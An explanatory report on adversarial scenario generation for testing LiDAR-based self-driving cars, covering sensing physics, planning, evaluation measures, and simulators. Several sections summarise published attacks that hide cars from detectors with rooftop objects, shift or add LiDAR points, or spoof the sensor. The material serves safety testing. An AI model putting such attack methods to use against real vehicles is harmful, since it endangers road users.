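# Adversarial driving scenarios that test both sensing and planning in LiDAR-based self-driving cars

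## How does a LiDAR-based self-driving car see and plan, and what is an adversarial scenario?

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Many self-driving cars carry several, usually alongside cameras and radar, and their software uses the measurements to find other road users and choose a path among them. Such a car can crash because the software wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do, failed to detect a pedestrian, or let a small error in one part grow into a large one in a later part.

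The situations that expose these faults are rare, and some are too dangerous to stage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, gives the example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Adversarial scenario generation searches for such situations in simulation. A program alters a traffic scene, works out what the LiDAR would have measured there, runs the car's software on those measurements, and keeps the alterations that produce the worst driving. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) altered how other vehicles move, and *ADV3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi and two universities, altered their shape.

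### From laser pulse to point cloud

A pulsed LiDAR fires a short burst of near-infrared light and measures the delay before the reflection arrives. The light covers the distance twice, out and back, so:

range = speed of light × time / 2

A laser pulse returns from a wall 60 m away after about 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured range by 15 cm. According to *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020), the received power falls with the square of the range, so a surface at 60 m returns a ninth of the power it would return at 20 m. Rain, fog and poorly reflecting surfaces reduce the received power further.

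One pulse gives one distance in one direction. The classic automotive design stacks several dozen lasers at fixed vertical angles and spins them through a full circle, often ten times a second. Each full scan is called a sweep, and the 3D points it produces are called a point cloud. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) lists about 34,000 points per frame for nuScenes and 177,000 for the Waymo Open Dataset, two public driving datasets recorded with pulsed sensors. The AevaScenes dataset was recorded with a newer kind of LiDAR that emits a continuous beam of changing frequency, which lets it measure each point's speed along the beam as well as its distance.

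The same measurements also fit into a grid called a range image. In the definition that *RangeDet* (2021) uses, every row shares a vertical angle, every column shares a horizontal angle, and each cell holds the measured range. With range r, horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ, ordinary trigonometry recovers the point:

x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ

The cells can store other measurements besides range. *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023), a Waymo dataset for motion forecasting, also records the strength of each return, how much the pulse had stretched, and the vehicle's position at that instant, because the car moves during a sweep.

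The grid lets us estimate how many points land on an object. Li and Ibanez-Guzman show a range image with 1,800 columns around the full circle, or one every 0.2°. A car 1.8 m wide, viewed squarely from behind at 20 m, spans 2 × arctan(0.9/20), or about 5.2°, and gets about 26 columns of points. At 60 m it spans 1.7° and gets about 9. The number of rows also falls to about a third, so the car gets roughly a ninth as many points at 60 m as at 20 m. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) reports that the top LiDAR in the Waymo Open Dataset has 2,650 columns, which would give the same car about 38 columns at 20 m and 13 at 60 m. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate that objects in the common datasets get fewer than ten points beyond roughly 150 m. Four of those five authors work for Aeva, which sells the newer kind of sensor, but the geometry alone also implies that distant objects get few points.

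Points can be missing because of distance or because of occlusion, when one object hides another. A pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets, so the car at 20 m casts a shadow that is 3.6 m wide 40 m from the sensor. A pedestrian standing in that shadow returns no points, even though the sensor is working correctly. The software has to allow for the possibility that someone is in this gap in the point cloud.

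### One car's way from points to a planned path

The driving system is all the software that turns sensor data into planned motion, which papers also call the autonomy stack. In this report, the tested car is the self-driving vehicle under test, which papers call the ego vehicle or SDV. An actor is any other road user.

A car 60 m ahead in the next lane might have nine columns of LiDAR points on its rear. The perception system has to detect the car from those points. Li and Ibanez-Guzman describe older methods that remove the ground points, group the remaining points by distance, and classify each group by its shape. Neural networks locate and classify objects in one pass. The output is usually a box with a position, size and heading, along with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. When only the rear of the car has points, the network estimates the box's length largely from the cars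 in its training data.

Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier sweeps and estimates its speed. If the box has moved 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, the actor is moving at 25 m/s. Because the interval is so short, a position error of 20 cm in a single sweep would put the speed estimate off by 2 m/s. Trackers therefore smooth over several sweeps, commonly with a Kalman filter, which blends the position expected from past motion with the one just measured.

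Prediction extends the track a few seconds ahead, often as several alternatives: the actor stays in its lane, or it cuts in. Planning compares possible paths for the tested car and picks the one with the lowest cost, where cost covers collisions, traffic rules and comfort. Wang and colleagues write the whole chain as a single minimisation:

τ* = arg min C(τ, x)

Here τ is a candidate path, C is its cost, and x is everything the system receives, including the point clouds and the map. Because x is raw data, an error at any stage of processing can lead to a bad choice of τ*.

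Suppose half of that false 2 m/s survives the smoothing and points sideways. The forecast then puts the actor 3 m to one side after three seconds, which is most of a lane. The actor is driving straight but appears to be cutting in, so the tested car brakes hard unnecessarily. If perception misses an actor entirely, the tested car can hit it without braking.

Sensing errors do not always change how the car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, traced how faults pass between stages. Tracking can keep an intermittent false object in place during sweeps in which it disappears, and prediction can turn a false object at medium distance into an apparent conflict close by. Either stage can also filter the error out. A phantom that lasts one sweep may never become a track, and a missed car on a side street may not affect the planned path. They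 conclude that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the system, which is the main reason to test the whole chain together.

### Modular, jointly trained and imitative systems

In a modular system, engineers develop perception, prediction and planning separately, and they can inspect every bounding box and every forecast. The weakness is in the connections between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector may score well on a detection metric that has little to do with what the planner needs.

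Direct imitation replaces separate modules with a single network that takes sensor data and outputs steering commands or a path. The network is trained to copy recorded human drivers. ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped road images to steering, worked this way, as did the later PilotNet. Once such a network drifts away from what the human drivers did, it encounters situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors compound.

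Modular end-to-end systems, as *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls them, fall between the two. They train perception, prediction and planning together towards a shared objective but still produce intermediate outputs a person can read. Instead of boxes, some predict occupancy, which is the probability that something will be in each patch of road at each future moment.

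Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current system of this mixed kind. The system fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, passes training signals through the whole model, and represents objects and road elements explicitly. A separate layer checks every proposed path. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in this design, argues that a pure sensor-to-steering network is too opaque to trust. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve and Tesla have moved towards a single network for the driving task. However, "end-to-end" is a loose label, and a single network may still have parts that people can interpret.

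After a car trained by direct imitation crashes, a tester has little to examine besides the bad path it planned. If the system also produces boxes or occupancy maps, a tester investigating why the car hit a pedestrian can check whether the system missed the pedestrian, forecast their movement wrongly, or forecast it correctly but still planned a path that hit them.

### The measures

Six measures recur in the experiments.

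| Measure | What it records | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of scenarios in which the tested car hits an actor within a set time, such as 5 s | % |
| Average precision (AP) at a given overlap | How completely and correctly the detector finds actors | %, higher is better |
| Displacement error | Distance between an actor's forecast and actual positions | m |
| Distance from the human trajectory | Distance between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment | m |
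| Lateral acceleration | Sideways acceleration of the tested car | m/s² |
| Jerk | How fast acceleration changes | m/s³ |

Average precision (AP) needs a rule for when a detected box counts as correct. The rule is usually a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the detected and true boxes share, divided by the volume that the two cover together. Under a strict threshold of 0.7, a box of exactly the right size and heading for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fails if it is 32 cm too far to one side or 79 cm too far forward. The evaluation then goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident. As more boxes are included, recall (the share of real actors found) rises, while precision (the share of boxes that are correct) tends to fall. AP is precision averaged over the range of recall.

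Two AP figures are comparable only if they use the same matching rule. Narasimhan and colleagues count a vehicle as found when the centre of the predicted box is within 2 m of the true centre, so a box that fails a 0.7 overlap threshold can still pass. For systems that output occupancy, testers may use the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), computed on the occupied patches.

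Average displacement error (ADE) takes the distance between forecast position p and true position g at each of H future moments, and averages them:

ADE = (1/H) Σ ‖g − p‖

When a system makes several forecasts for one actor, papers report either the mean error over all of them or the error of the best one (minADE). minADE is lenient, because a system that lists the true outcome as one unlikely possibility among six still scores zero error.

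Scoring a plan by its distance from the human driver's trajectory is convenient because the recording already contains that trajectory, but it penalises any plan that differs from what the human did, including a safe one. Guan and colleagues judge that such distances often fail to capture collision avoidance, progress along the route, or recovery from mistakes. The comparison is also harder to justify in an altered scene, because the human was driving in the original traffic.

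Lateral acceleration and jerk are comfort measures. A car that takes a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Braking that builds from zero to 3 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of magnitude 6 m/s³. High values can result from a swerve that narrowly avoided a crash or from a stop for an object that was never there, and the two cannot be distinguished from the values alone.

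### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester scores the car's plan, but the plan does not change what the car senses next. Wang and colleagues gave each driving system one second of past LiDAR data, moved the car along the system's plan for the next five seconds, and recorded what the car hit.

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change its position and therefore its later sensor data. In the cycle *ADV3D* describes, the simulator produces LiDAR data for the car's current position, and the driving system returns a command such as steering or braking. The simulator then moves the car accordingly, moves the other actors, and produces new data. A 20-second scenario with ten LiDAR sweeps per second repeats this cycle 200 times.

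The choice affects the result in both directions. A real car replans continually, so it may miss an actor at 60 m but detect it at 40 m, in time to brake. A test that holds the car to a single five-second plan rules out that recovery and can count a collision that would not have happened. But a slight error in braking or steering also changes the car's position, and therefore its view and what is hidden from it, and an open-loop test does not capture the consequences.

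Some writers use "closed-loop" more strictly, including Waymo, which describes closed-loop simulation as one where the surrounding traffic also responds to the tested car. *ADV3D* treats responsive traffic as an additional test condition. A "closed-loop" result may therefore involve actors that follow a fixed script, even if that means driving into a stopped car.

### Searching for the failure

An adversarial scenario is a traffic situation found by searching for cases where the driving system fails or performs badly. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the search changes how a nearby bus moves, and the tested car hits a crossing pedestrian.

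The search is usually a black-box optimisation, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, not its internals or gradients (the derivatives that would show which small change does most damage). The program proposes a change, rebuilds the LiDAR data, runs the driving system, and computes a score that is higher for worse driving. It uses the scores so far to choose the next proposal. Because the procedure does not depend on how the system works inside, it applies to modular, jointly trained and imitative systems. Each try requires a full run of the simulator and driving system. The search returns only the worst case it found, so a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

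The program also needs limits on what it may change. No driver could avoid hitting a truck that appears from nowhere 5 m ahead, so finding that scenario is useless. Much of the skill in this work goes into setting these limits. The program can change three things.

An adversarial scenario can change how actors move. A vehicle may brake, drift or merge at an awkward moment, which makes its movement harder to forecast. The area it blocks from the LiDAR moves with it, so a change in movement can also hide another actor.

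An adversarial scenario can change the shapes of the actors around the car. Even if a vehicle keeps the same path and speed, giving it an unusual outline changes where LiDAR pulses reflect off it, so the detector may misplace the vehicle or fail to detect it.

An adversarial scenario can also change the signal that reaches the sensor. LiDAR spoofing interferes with the light signal to add false points to the point cloud or remove real ones, without moving any vehicle or pedestrian.

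The word "adversarial" describes the search for scenarios and implies nothing about the intentions of the people in them. A van that merges awkwardly or a vehicle with an odd shape may be an accidental hazard, and its importance depends on how often it occurs. Spoofing is a deliberate attack, so its frequency matters little compared with whether an attacker has the equipment, can aim it, and can keep up the deception for long enough. The same kind of change can be accidental or deliberate. Somebody can cut in on purpose or mount a misleading object on a roof, and strong sunlight or another car's LiDAR can disturb a pulsed sensor without an attacker.

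## What do tests of the planner alone or the detector alone miss?

Many tests of self-driving software look for failures in only one part of the driving system. A planner-only test gives the planner the true position of every actor, so no actor can go undetected. A detector-only test scores the detector's bounding boxes without simulating how the car would brake or swerve in response. Both kinds take few resources to run, and researchers still published new ones in 2026. Neither can find a crash that depends on both how late the car detected someone and how fast it was going at the time.

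### Planners that receive true positions

In an early example, *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to train a program to place a cyclist where a turning car would hit them. The program chose the cyclist's two starting coordinates, the direction they faced, and how close the car had to come before they set off. Its reward rose as the car and cyclist came closer, with a bonus for a collision and a penalty for starting the cyclist too near the car's route. The program learned to adapt these choices to the car's route and speed, and found risky scenarios more efficiently than a grid search or hand-made designs.

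The car tested in that study was a simple route follower with a PID controller, a standard feedback loop that corrects deviations from a target. The collisions therefore show where a cyclist and a car would reach the same point at the same time, but little about how a capable planner would respond.

Newer generators test planners that react to traffic. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to plan for the tested car and to control an adversary. A diffusion model learns to recover recorded trajectories from copies with random noise added. It then produces a new trajectory by starting from pure noise and removing some at each step until a plausible path remains. The model in this paper produces paths for the tested car and its nearest neighbours together. It was trained on nuPlan, a planning benchmark with 1,500 hours of human driving and a closed-loop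 simulator.

Left alone, the model produces ordinary traffic. Guided sampling pushes it towards rarer behaviour without retraining. The tester writes an energy function E that is low for the behaviour they want, and then aims to draw trajectories from this distribution:

p(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(−β E(x))

Here q(x) is the probability of trajectory x under the trained model, and β is the weight on the energy E. If the model makes a hard cut-in 1,000 times less likely than staying in lane, the two become equally likely once the cut-in's advantage in βE reaches ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Because q(x) stays in the formula, a manoeuvre that almost never occurs in the recordings remains unlikely unless the guidance is very strong.

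The sampler approximates this distribution step by step. At each step, the model estimates the finished trajectory and the program computes the energy of that estimate. The sampler then uses the gradient of that energy to choose which way to nudge the adversary's positions before the next step. Early estimates are poor because the trajectory is still mostly noise, so Pal and colleagues apply the nudges only towards the end. They use 20 steps instead of the 10 in earlier work to allow more nudges.

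For a cut-in, the energy is the mean squared distance between the adversary and the centre line of the tested car's lane. For braking, it penalises the adversary for travelling farther than it would at a target speed. If the target speed is 15 m/s and the adversary covers 18 m in the first second, the extra 3 m adds 9 m² at that moment. At intersections, the energy rewards a short time to collision. Aiming the adversary at the tested car's current position tended to cause abrupt crashes that no planner could avoid, so Pal and colleagues aim it at the car's expected position slightly later. Another term keeps the adversary on the road.

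In the simulation, the planner under test drives one car and the guided model drives the adversary, which adapts to the tested car's reactions. Other vehicles follow a car-following formula, and pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives the map and a list of actor positions and past movements, but no point cloud.

In the main experiment, the researchers combined braking with a cut-in across 25 scenes they picked by hand from a set of 1,118. They tested an existing system, Diffusion Planner, and their own variant, SSDS-DP. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 4% to 23% for Diffusion Planner and from 4% to 26% for SSDS-DP. The overall nuPlan score, out of 100, fell from 80.5 to 67.3 for Diffusion Planner and from 84.7 to 54.0 for SSDS-DP.

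Pal and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark score does not guarantee robustness. That is probably true, but these figures only weakly support it. The gap in collisions is less than one scene in 25, and on the full benchmark, neither planner was clearly better after training on the largest dataset. A more useful finding is that both planners responded to cut-ins and braking by slowing down, never by trying to steer around the adversary. Both struggled at intersections, where braking alone could not resolve the conflict.

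Other planner-only generators coordinate several vehicles. In *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one vehicle causes the conflict while up to two others narrow the tested car's escape routes without touching it. The method caused a collision in 92.6% of scenarios when the tested car replayed its recorded path and so could not take evasive action. Each vehicle's record includes its position, speed, acceleration, heading, size and type, but not whether the tested car's sensors could detect it. A vehicle that blocks an escape route will often also block part of the LiDAR's view, but this test leaves out the blocked view.

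### Detectors that never drive

The first detector-only attacks used single objects. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used a method called *LiDAR-Adv* to generate a shape, which the researchers 3D-printed and scanned from a moving car. The LiDAR perception module of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, missed the object in all 36 frames. The module also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, so part of the difficulty was in detecting any unfamiliar object of that kind.

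Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a rooftop object that would hide the car underneath it from the detector. They placed a sphere on the roof of a recorded car and calculated which laser pulses would hit it. They then ran the detector on the altered point cloud and moved the sphere's corner points to lower the detector's confidence in every box that overlapped the car. They averaged this confidence over many cars to find one shape that worked in different scenes.

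On KITTI, an older public driving dataset, the most effective shape hid cars from the PIXOR detector about 80% of the time. The rate was 57.5% for PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% for PointRCNN, which works on individual points. An unmodified couch on the roof also hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases. When the researchers searched for the most effective way to turn the couch, slide it by up to 10 cm and move its corner points by up to 3 cm, the rate rose to 68.6%.

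Tu and colleagues counted a target as hidden when no box passed the strict 0.7 overlap threshold. In some of these cases, the detector may still have reported something close to the right place, which would have been enough for a planner to brake. But the search also lowered the detector's confidence, so many of the targets probably did disappear from its output.

It is less clear whether one shape can fool many detectors. In the CARLA simulator, *OBJVanish* (2025) found that varying a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, but combining several objects affected most of them.

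*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tests five attacks on two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. Three of the attacks add, remove or slightly shift points, and a fourth disrupts the network's internal features. These four use the detector's internals, while the fifth is a black-box search. The table gives results on nuScenes, and its last three columns show the percentage of original average precision that each detector lost.

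| Detector | How it groups points | Mean AP on unaltered data | Cars, points added | Cars, points shifted | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, points shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Vertical columns | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 23.9% |
| PillarNeSt | Vertical columns | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 38.9% |
| CenterPoint | Small cubes | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| FocalFormer3D | Small cubes | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 81.5% |

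FocalFormer3D was the most accurate detector on unaltered data, but it lost four fifths of its precision on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists when points were shifted slightly. Column-based detectors tolerated shifts better, probably because a column merges points at different heights, but they were more vulnerable to added points. The newer PillarNeSt lost much less than PointPillars when points were added but about twice as much when they were shifted. These results are more mixed than Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that newer detectors are as vulnerable as older ones.

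The black-box attack had almost no effect, with losses of no more than 2.6% on nuScenes. The researchers overgeneralize when they take this as evidence that the detectors resist black-box attacks in general, because this attack strictly limits the distances between the points it alters. Tu and colleagues' black-box search for a rooftop object did about as well as a gradient-based one on a version of PIXOR, because such an object can change the point cloud much more. A person could build a rooftop object, whereas a LiDAR may be unable to produce an arbitrary set of shifted points, since its lasers fire at fixed angles.

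Two other results from Chandorkar and colleagues matter for planning. Shifted points affected objects within 20 m about as badly as distant ones, even though nearby objects have many more points. When a detector still found an object, the heading was the most error-prone part of its bounding box. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and its detected heading is off by 10°, a forecast that follows that heading will place the car about 5 m to one side after three seconds. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that such errors could lead to risky plans. However, they did not run a tracker or planner, and a tracker that infers direction from movement could correct much of the error.

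### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A worked example shows how a crash can escape both kinds of test. A car travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m

A pedestrian walks into the road from behind a parked van, 30 m ahead of the car. A planner that receives true positions brakes and stops with 16.7 m to spare.

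Now give the car a LiDAR. The side of the van is 1.5 m from the line along which the sensor travels. The pedestrian crosses 3 m beyond the far end of the van. When they are 2 m from the sensor's line, the first laser pulse can reach them only once the car is 12 m away. The car travels 5 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 7 m:

impact speed = √(10² − 2 × 6 × 7) = √16 = 4 m/s

Suppose the tracker also waits for two more sweeps before it accepts the pedestrian as real. At ten sweeps per second, this delays braking by 0.2 s. The car travels another 2 m at full speed, and the impact speed rises by more than half, to 6.3 m/s. The same delay would be harmless if the pedestrian were in view at 30 m, but here the van hides the pedestrian until the car is too close to stop in time.

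The detector made no mistake in this example, because it found the pedestrian on the first sweep that contained enough points. Detector tests often leave out objects with very few points, and Tu and colleagues discarded every car with fewer than ten. The detector would therefore get full marks in a detector-only test and the planner would stop safely in a planner-only test, but the complete car would hit the pedestrian.

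The planner did make a mistake by approaching the parked van too fast. A careful driver would have slowed down because somebody might step out. At 9.3 m/s instead of 10, the car could have stopped within 12 m. With the slower tracker, it would have needed to approach at about 8.5 m/s. A planner-only test cannot reveal this mistake because it always gives the planner true positions, which leaves no hidden areas to slow down for.

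Wang and colleagues raised this objection to earlier scenario generators when they introduced AdvSim. Most of those generators gave the planner true positions, although dangerous situations often involve actors who are hidden or hard to locate and forecast. In their account, errors in detection and forecasting compound until the plan fails. A simple formula shows which part goes unmeasured:

P(crash) = P(timely) × P(crash | timely) + P(late) × P(crash | late)

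Neither a planner-only test nor a detector-only test measures P(crash | late), the probability of a crash when the car fails to locate an actor correctly while it can still avoid them. A planner-only test measures P(crash | timely), the probability of a crash when the car does locate the actor in time. A detector-only test measures how often the detector misses objects. This is related to P(late) but differs from it, because whether a detection is late also depends on the car's speed and position.

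Testing the planner alone also misdirects the search for dangerous scenarios. If the search program can move a bus, the most dangerous position may be one that hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR. A planner-only search gives no extra score for hiding the pedestrian, so nothing steers the program toward that position.

### Missed detections that change nothing

The opposite error is to treat every missed detection as dangerous. Without the van, the pedestrian would be in plain view at 30 m, and the car would have 16.7 m to spare. Because the car covers 1 m per sweep, the detector could miss the pedestrian for 16 sweeps in a row and the car would still stop in time, but a detector-only test would count 16 failures.

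Average precision penalizes a detector equally for missing a car whether or not the miss is dangerous. If the tested car is following a truck and the detector misses a car in front of the truck, the miss doesn't matter as long as the planner keeps its distance from the truck. The same miss becomes dangerous if the truck changes lanes and the missed car is stationary.

The rooftop object's 80% success rate doesn't show how long a car would stay undetected, because Tu and colleagues treated each car in each scene as a separate sample. If every sweep were an independent trial, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and most cars would be detected within a second. The sweeps are unlikely to be independent, since the object and the car stay the same and the viewing angle changes little between sweeps. Apollo missed a 3D-printed object in all 36 frames, which suggests that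 some misses can persist, though this was one object in one setting.

In AdvSim's tests of complete driving systems, the loss in detection accuracy was a poor guide to the rise in collisions. Two of the systems each lost between eight and nine points of average precision, but collisions within five seconds rose by 27.7 percentage points for one and 19.5 for the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to that system's planning costs, which combine hand-written safety rules with learned weights. The search tailored scenarios to each system, however, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

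### Why engineers still test the parts separately

Testing the planner and detector separately requires much less simulation. A planner-only simulator updates a short list of positions without tracing laser pulses or running a detector. In AdvSim's experiments, by contrast, each try took about three seconds of GPU time for a single five-second plan, and a closed-loop test has to produce new LiDAR data for every sweep. A detector test needs no traffic simulator, so Chandorkar and colleagues could compare four detectors under five attacks on two datasets using existing recordings.

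Testing the detector alone also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure and measure a remedy. Tu and colleagues built a second version of PIXOR that grouped points into columns but was otherwise the same. It resisted the rooftop object much better, so the original's way of representing its input must have caused the weakness. Training with random rooftop shapes then cut the attack's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4%, with no loss of precision on ordinary data. In a test of the whole system, a late detection, a poor forecast and a cautious planner could all have affected the result.

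Testing the planner alone also helps isolate the cause of a failure. When neither planner steered around a braking car, Pal and colleagues could rule out poor sensing. With a real detector, the danger might have been detected too late for the planners to do anything but brake.

Engineers therefore have good reason to test parts first, since a planner that crashes with perfect information is not ready for a test with LiDAR. But the results for one part may not show which problems most affect the car's driving. The object that lowers a detector's score most may have little effect on the car's path, so *ADV3D* compares searches aimed at one module with searches aimed at the whole system. A deliberate attack on the sensor may also lower the detector's score without changing the path much. To find the crash behind the van, a tester has to run the whole driving system on the point clouds that the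 LiDAR would have recorded with the van in that position.

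## How is recorded LiDAR data changed to match a scene that never happened?

No LiDAR recorded the van in its new position, so a program has to work out what the sensor would have measured. The road surface and buildings haven't moved, so the program only has to generate the points that the van would return from its new position and the points that would come from whatever the van used to hide.

*LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator that AdvSim uses. Most of the researchers worked at Uber's self-driving unit, and they built the simulator from data that the company's test cars had recorded.

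### A street and 25,000 vehicles from real drives

Earlier simulators such as CARLA relied on streets and vehicles drawn by artists. CARLA's original LiDAR bounced its rays off each vehicle's collision hull, a crude shell that a game engine uses to detect contact. A detector trained on that data reached an average precision of 11.5% on real KITTI sweeps at the strict 0.7 overlap threshold. When Manivasagam and colleagues gave CARLA's LiDAR the detailed vehicle shapes instead, the figure rose to 42.2%. Training on LiDARsim data gave 73.7%, compared with 80.0% for real KITTI data.

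To build a background, Uber's cars drove each street about three times. Software aligned the LiDAR sweeps to within centimetres, removed the points on moving objects, and merged the rest into one dense point cloud. It then kept one point per 4 cm cube and replaced it with a surfel, a small flat disc tilted to match the surrounding surface. Each surfel also stored the strength of the original return and the distance and angle at which the LiDAR measured it.

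Vehicles are harder because a passing car usually sees only part of them. The software collected the points inside a vehicle's hand-labelled box over 25 seconds of driving and lined them up as if the vehicle had stood still. It then mirrored them across the vehicle's long axis, so a car seen only from the left also got a right side. This produced more than 25,000 models, including vehicles with open boots and bicycles on the roof. Mirroring can add false details, such as a second open door on a car that had only one. The method also assumes a rigid shape, so Manivasagam and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists for later work.

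The variety improved detection. On Uber's data, detectors trained with these models reached 71.6% AP on real sweeps, compared with 65.9% for detectors trained with 140 vehicles drawn on a computer.

### Rays that never come back

Given a street, some vehicles and a sensor position, the simulator casts a ray in each laser direction and finds the nearest disc it hits. The sensor moves during a sweep, so each ray starts from a slightly different place:

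c = c₀ + (t − t₀) v

Here c₀ is the sensor's position at the start of the sweep, v is its velocity, and t − t₀ is the time since the start. At 20 m/s, the sensor travels 2 m during a 0.1-second sweep. Other vehicles move too, so the simulator updates their positions 360 times per sweep.

The result looks realistic but has too many points. Real sweeps had about 10% fewer, because a real sensor can't detect a reflection that is too weak. Suppose the LiDAR recorded a car at 15 m and the program moves it to 60 m. Each return would have a sixteenth of its original power, so the sensor may miss patches of dark paint that it detected at 15 m.

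LiDARsim uses a neural network to predict these losses. For each ray, the network receives the simulated distance and angle, the details stored with the disc, and the number of the laser that fired. It outputs the probability that the ray returns, which it learned by comparing simulated sweeps with real sweeps of the same scenes. The simulator then randomly keeps or drops each ray according to that probability. If every ray on a door had a 90% chance of returning, a fixed cut-off of 50% would wrongly keep them all, while a random draw removes about one in ten.

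Manivasagam and colleagues trained detectors on sweeps with different kinds of losses and tested them on real data.

| Training data | AP on real sweeps |
|---|---|
| Simulated, every ray returns | 69.2% |
| Simulated, random 10% removed | 69.4% |
| Simulated, losses predicted by the network | 71.6% |
| Simulated, losses copied from the real sweep | 72.3% |
| Real sweeps | 75.2% |

Removing the right number of LiDAR points at random barely helped, so which points are missing must matter more than how many. Even a perfect copy of the pattern of missing points left a 2.9-point gap, probably because of errors in the shapes and positions of the simulated surfaces.

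### One ray through AdvSim's edit

To save time during its search, AdvSim keeps the recorded sweep and replaces only the regions that the movement affects. It replaces them in range images, where each cell holds the distance along one ray.

For example, suppose that a ray hit a car at 15 m in the recording. The search moves that car away and puts a vehicle at 12 m in the same direction.

| Step | Distance in the sweep | Simulated distance | Result |
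|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 15 m, the car | none | 15 m |
| Delete the points inside the car's box | empty | none | empty |
| Fill the gap from the background model | empty | 40 m, a wall | 40 m |
| Insert the vehicle in its new place | 40 m | 12 m, the vehicle | 12 m |

In the last two steps, the program compares two range images cell by cell and keeps the shorter distance. If an empty cell counts as infinitely far away, one rule covers both steps:

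r_new = min(r_sweep, r_simulated)

The shorter distance is right because a laser pulse stops at the first solid surface. If the recording also had a parked van at 9 m on this ray, the rule would keep the van's point, and the van would hide part of the inserted vehicle.

Deleting the car's points without filling the gap would leave a shadow with no object to cause it, and a detector might respond oddly to that. Inserting a vehicle without removing the points behind it would also be wrong, because a real vehicle would block the laser pulses that produced those points. At 12 m, a vehicle 1.8 m wide hides 6 m of the wall, along with any pedestrian standing in that strip.

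Keeping the smaller of the simulated and recorded distances gives the wrong result where the inserted vehicle returns no pulse. Suppose a ray hits black paint on the vehicle's door at 12 m and the network predicts no return. The cell in the simulated image is then empty, so the merge would keep the recorded wall at 40 m, as if the door were transparent. A correct merge has to record that the vehicle blocked the ray even though no light came back.

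The background model also has no people in it, so the edited scene can be emptier than the real street was. If a pedestrian was walking behind the original car and the LiDAR never detected them, removing the car reveals an empty pavement.

Wang and colleagues could reuse the same simulated background for every proposed movement because the sensor always followed the recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the car can brake or steer in response, so it leaves that path. The LiDAR's rays then start from new positions, and the recorded points no longer fit. This kind of test needs a model that can produce a complete sweep from wherever the car goes.

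### Neural fields and Gaussian splatting

*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator for closed-loop tests that produces both camera images and LiDAR sweeps from one model of the scene. It represents the static background and the moving actors as separate neural fields, so a tester can move the actors. These fields use a network and a 3D grid to describe what occupies each position in space. Training adjusts them until the images and sweeps they produce match the recorded ones. *UniSim* fills in the unseen side of a vehicle using a learned model of what such objects look like, whereas LiDARsim mirrors the visible side.

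In a neural field, a surface can be partly transparent. The simulator averages the distances of everything along the ray, with weights that depend on opacity:

r = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, where wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th sample and αᵢ is its opacity. Suppose a ray grazes the edge of the vehicle at 12 m, where the model has an opacity of 0.8, and then reaches the opaque wall at 40 m. The average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40 = 17.6 m, which puts a point in empty air between the vehicle and the wall.

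Neural fields are also slow, because the simulator queries the model at many positions along every ray. Gaussian splatting is faster because it replaces the field with a few million soft-edged ellipsoids or discs, called Gaussians, and the simulator evaluates only those near each ray. Each Gaussian has its own position, shape and opacity. The discs resemble LiDARsim's surfels, but an optimiser adjusts them until the simulated sweeps match the recording. The averaging formula stays the same, so floating points remain a problem. *Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deletes any point whose contributing distances are too spread out, which should remove the point at 17.6 m.

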